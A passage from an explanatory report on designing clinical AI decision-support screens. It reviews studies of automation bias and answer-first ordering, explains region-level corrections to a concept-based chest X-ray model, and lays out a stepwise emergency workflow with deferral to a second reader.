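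Answering before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. In the last ten recordings, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A rough test on the reported averages suggests that this gap by itself could be due to chance (p of about 0.09). The participants' unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so they could still hear the murmurs but dropped correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

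Participants lost confidence in their own first answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, and in the last ten recordings the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound. Even so, committing to an answer did little to help participants stick to it.

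Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. The trial included 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. On written cases, doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that may be due to chance. With ordinary reference sources alone, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

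One would expect this when a system scores higher than its users, since moving towards its answers raises their average. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order helps doctors catch them. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631. This difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

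The AI was also less independent when it went second, because its input included the doctor's answer. In a sample of 29 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A concept encoder avoids this problem because it computes its values from the image alone.

Together, these experiments don't justify making a hurried clinician judge every concept before she sees the model's values. Hiding only the value for the one concept the software asks about would add little time, since she has to look at the image anyway, and it would prevent her from simply agreeing with the model.

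The software then needs a rule for disagreements. As shown earlier, the user is more likely than the model to be right only if she judges that concept more accurately, so her answer should automatically replace the model's only for concepts she is likely to judge better. For the others, the screen can reveal the model's value, outline the area and let her look again, although the heart-sound experiment suggests that some people will then give up a correct answer.

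A warning may be a quicker way to make doctors think than having them answer first, because they can read it at a glance and don't have to make a separate judgement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a traffic light shown together with the AI's benchmark accuracy raised doctors' scores, as described earlier. No trial described here compared the two methods on the same task.

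### Correcting a region of the image

Huy and colleagues' system lets a doctor correct the model when she notices that it is relying on the wrong part of an X-ray, or when she sees something odd that she can't name. The system stores an atlas of small image patches from earlier X-rays, 100 for each of 14 concepts. It compares every part of a new X-ray with these patches and gives each concept a score based on the closest match, and the diagnosis depends on those scores. For each concept, the doctor sees the best match in the atlas next to the matching area of her patient's X-ray.

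In Huy and colleagues' illustration of how the system works, it reports pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, because it has found "lung fluid" and an "enlarged heart". The doctor sees that the heart is normal and rejects that concept, which sets its scores to zero. She draws one box around the area the system mistook for fluid, to make the system ignore it, and another around a cloudy patch that it should consider. The prediction changes to tuberculosis. This example is not evidence that such corrections usually succeed.

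The software multiplies each match by 1 inside a box marked "look here", by 0 inside a box marked "ignore" and by 0.2 everywhere else, then takes the highest remaining match for each concept. Suppose the best match for a concept is 0.85 and lies outside both boxes, while a match of 0.40 lies inside the "look here" box. The 0.85 drops to 0.17, so 0.40 becomes the concept's score. Drawing one box could therefore hide a second disease elsewhere in the lungs.

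Huy and colleagues tested the corrections with one medical student and one person without medical training, using a collection of tuberculosis X-rays. They measured the F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or reports false ones.

| Who corrected | Type of correction | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 94.4 |
| Non-expert | Boxes | 94.5 |
| Medical student | Boxes | 94.7 |
| Medical student | Rejecting concepts | 95.1 |
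| Medical student | Both | 94.9 |
| A program using the dataset's boxes | Boxes | 94.9 |

Each role had one person and the gains were below one point, so these results show only that the corrections did no obvious harm. Even perfectly placed boxes added half a point, so there was little to gain on this dataset. The paper doesn't report how long corrections took, but drawing a box almost certainly takes longer than pressing a button.

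Region-level correction could still suit non-specialists. A nurse can mark a pen, a wire or the edge of the image as irrelevant without knowing any radiology, and can point to a shadow without naming it. The system lets users reject a concept but not add one. Huy and colleagues chose this because setting a suitable score for every concept would overburden the doctor. If the model misses a finding, however, users can only draw a box and hope that the model identifies it.

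A specialist can also correct the atlas once for all later patients. When a doctor removed patches that showed the wrong thing, the spot that contributed most to a tuberculosis prediction fell inside the area marked as diseased 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%. The F1 score fell slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suspect that the original system got part of its accuracy from shortcuts, such as irrelevant marks that happen to appear alongside a disease. This cleanup takes no time during a shift and gives users more reliable outlines to check.

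### Showing the new diagnosis and undoing a change

Software can recalculate the diagnosis in a fraction of a second, but updating it after every click tempts people to adjust their entries until they get the answer they already prefer or, as some clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study may have done, to move a control just to see what happens. Such experiments are useful in training because they can teach people how the model works, but on a real case they produce entries that do not record what the clinician saw.

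It is safer to let her finish answering and then show the old and new diagnoses side by side, with the concept that changed the diagnosis. If one click has changed "refer" to "send home", she should see that before she confirms it. This adds one click and a few seconds of reading. The studies described here did not compare immediate with delayed updates, so this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than a direct test.

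The screen needs a "reset to model's value" button as well as a switch, so that users can undo a change. Suppose a user marks the veil as present, which raises the risk from 44% to 66%, and then realises that it was glare. If she flips the switch back to "absent", the software enters 0 rather than the model's original 0.35. This removes the model's uncertainty about the veil, so the risk falls to 33% instead of returning to 44%.

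For the same reason, pressing "agree" should record that she checked the concept without changing its value. When Skirzyński and colleagues entered models' own answers as corrections, some models became much less accurate.

### When should someone else look?

Software can defer a case when its confidence is too low. Joren and colleagues illustrate this with a melanoma model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90%. At 62%, it withholds an answer and prompts an expert to confirm two findings, which raises its confidence enough to answer. If the model's probabilities are accurate, at least 90% of the answers it gives will be correct. However, Joren and colleagues assume that whoever confirms the findings is always right. A hurried user's mistake could raise the model's confidence in a wrong diagnosis above 90% and keep the case from reaching a specialist.

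The screen should send some cases to another reviewer, depending on the user's answers and corrections. If she answers "cannot tell" about a concept that would change the treatment, the case should go to someone who can judge that concept. Someone else should also check any correction that would cancel a referral or a treatment, because hurried people tend to miss findings.

Requiring two people to agree on a change filters out many mistakes. The hurried user described earlier fixed 60% of errors and spoiled 5% of correct values. With a model that is right 95% of the time, her changes would lower accuracy to about 93%. A second person with the same error rates could check just the values she changed, and the software could keep a change only if both agree. If their errors are independent, together they would fix 36% of the model's errors and spoil 0.25% of its correct values, raising accuracy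 to almost 97%.

The second reader would have to look at about eight concepts in every hundred. The real benefit would be smaller, since a blurred image misleads both readers. The second reader should answer without seeing the first reader's choice, because colleagues can sway each other. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, the "nurse" swayed two junior doctors.

Both readers may miss that the system has begun to fail. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for this, since they can see patterns across many patients. For example, a sudden rise in corrections to one concept could point to a new scanner or a faulty update.

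### An emergency workflow

Suppose a junior doctor is working at night with a radiologist available remotely, and a concept model flags a possible collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. If the patient is struggling to breathe, the doctor treats her without waiting for the software. Otherwise, the case could go through the following steps. The times are rough guesses, and "untested" means no study described here tested the step with users.

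| Step | Added time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An alert appears with the X-ray | 5 seconds | **Tested with clinicians.** Alerts brought no clear benefit on live emergency calls |
| 2. The screen outlines an area and asks about one concept, hiding the model's value | None | **Untested.** Clinicians have answered first only for whole diagnoses, with mixed results |
| 3. The doctor marks the concept "present" or "absent" | 10 seconds | **Tested with lay users.** Switches gave little or no clear benefit with birds and emails |
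| 4. If she can't judge it, she presses "cannot tell", and the model's value stays | None beyond step 3 | **Untested.** Lay users have entered probabilities instead |
| 5. If she disagrees on a concept the model usually gets right, she sees its value and answers again | 10 seconds | **Untested** |
| 6. The old and new diagnoses appear side by side | 5 seconds | **Untested** |
| 7. A traffic light shows how far to trust the result | A glance | **Tested with clinicians.** Together with an accuracy figure, it raised scores on written cases |
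| 8. The radiologist reviews the case if the doctor couldn't judge a decisive concept or her change would cancel treatment | Minutes | **Untested.** Joren and colleagues only simulated confirmation by an expert |
| 9. The doctor accepts or overrides the diagnosis | None beyond her usual decision | **Tested with clinicians.** In a simulated ward, they stopped most unsafe advice but also some safe advice |
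| 10. The software logs the original values, her answers and the decision | None | **Untested.** Arun and colleagues designed their log after the usability test |

A doctor who agrees with the model would need about 20 seconds per alert, or about 13 minutes for 40 such alerts in a shift. If she is called away before answering, the software should keep the model's value, log the concept as "not checked" and leave the alert open for whoever takes over the patient.
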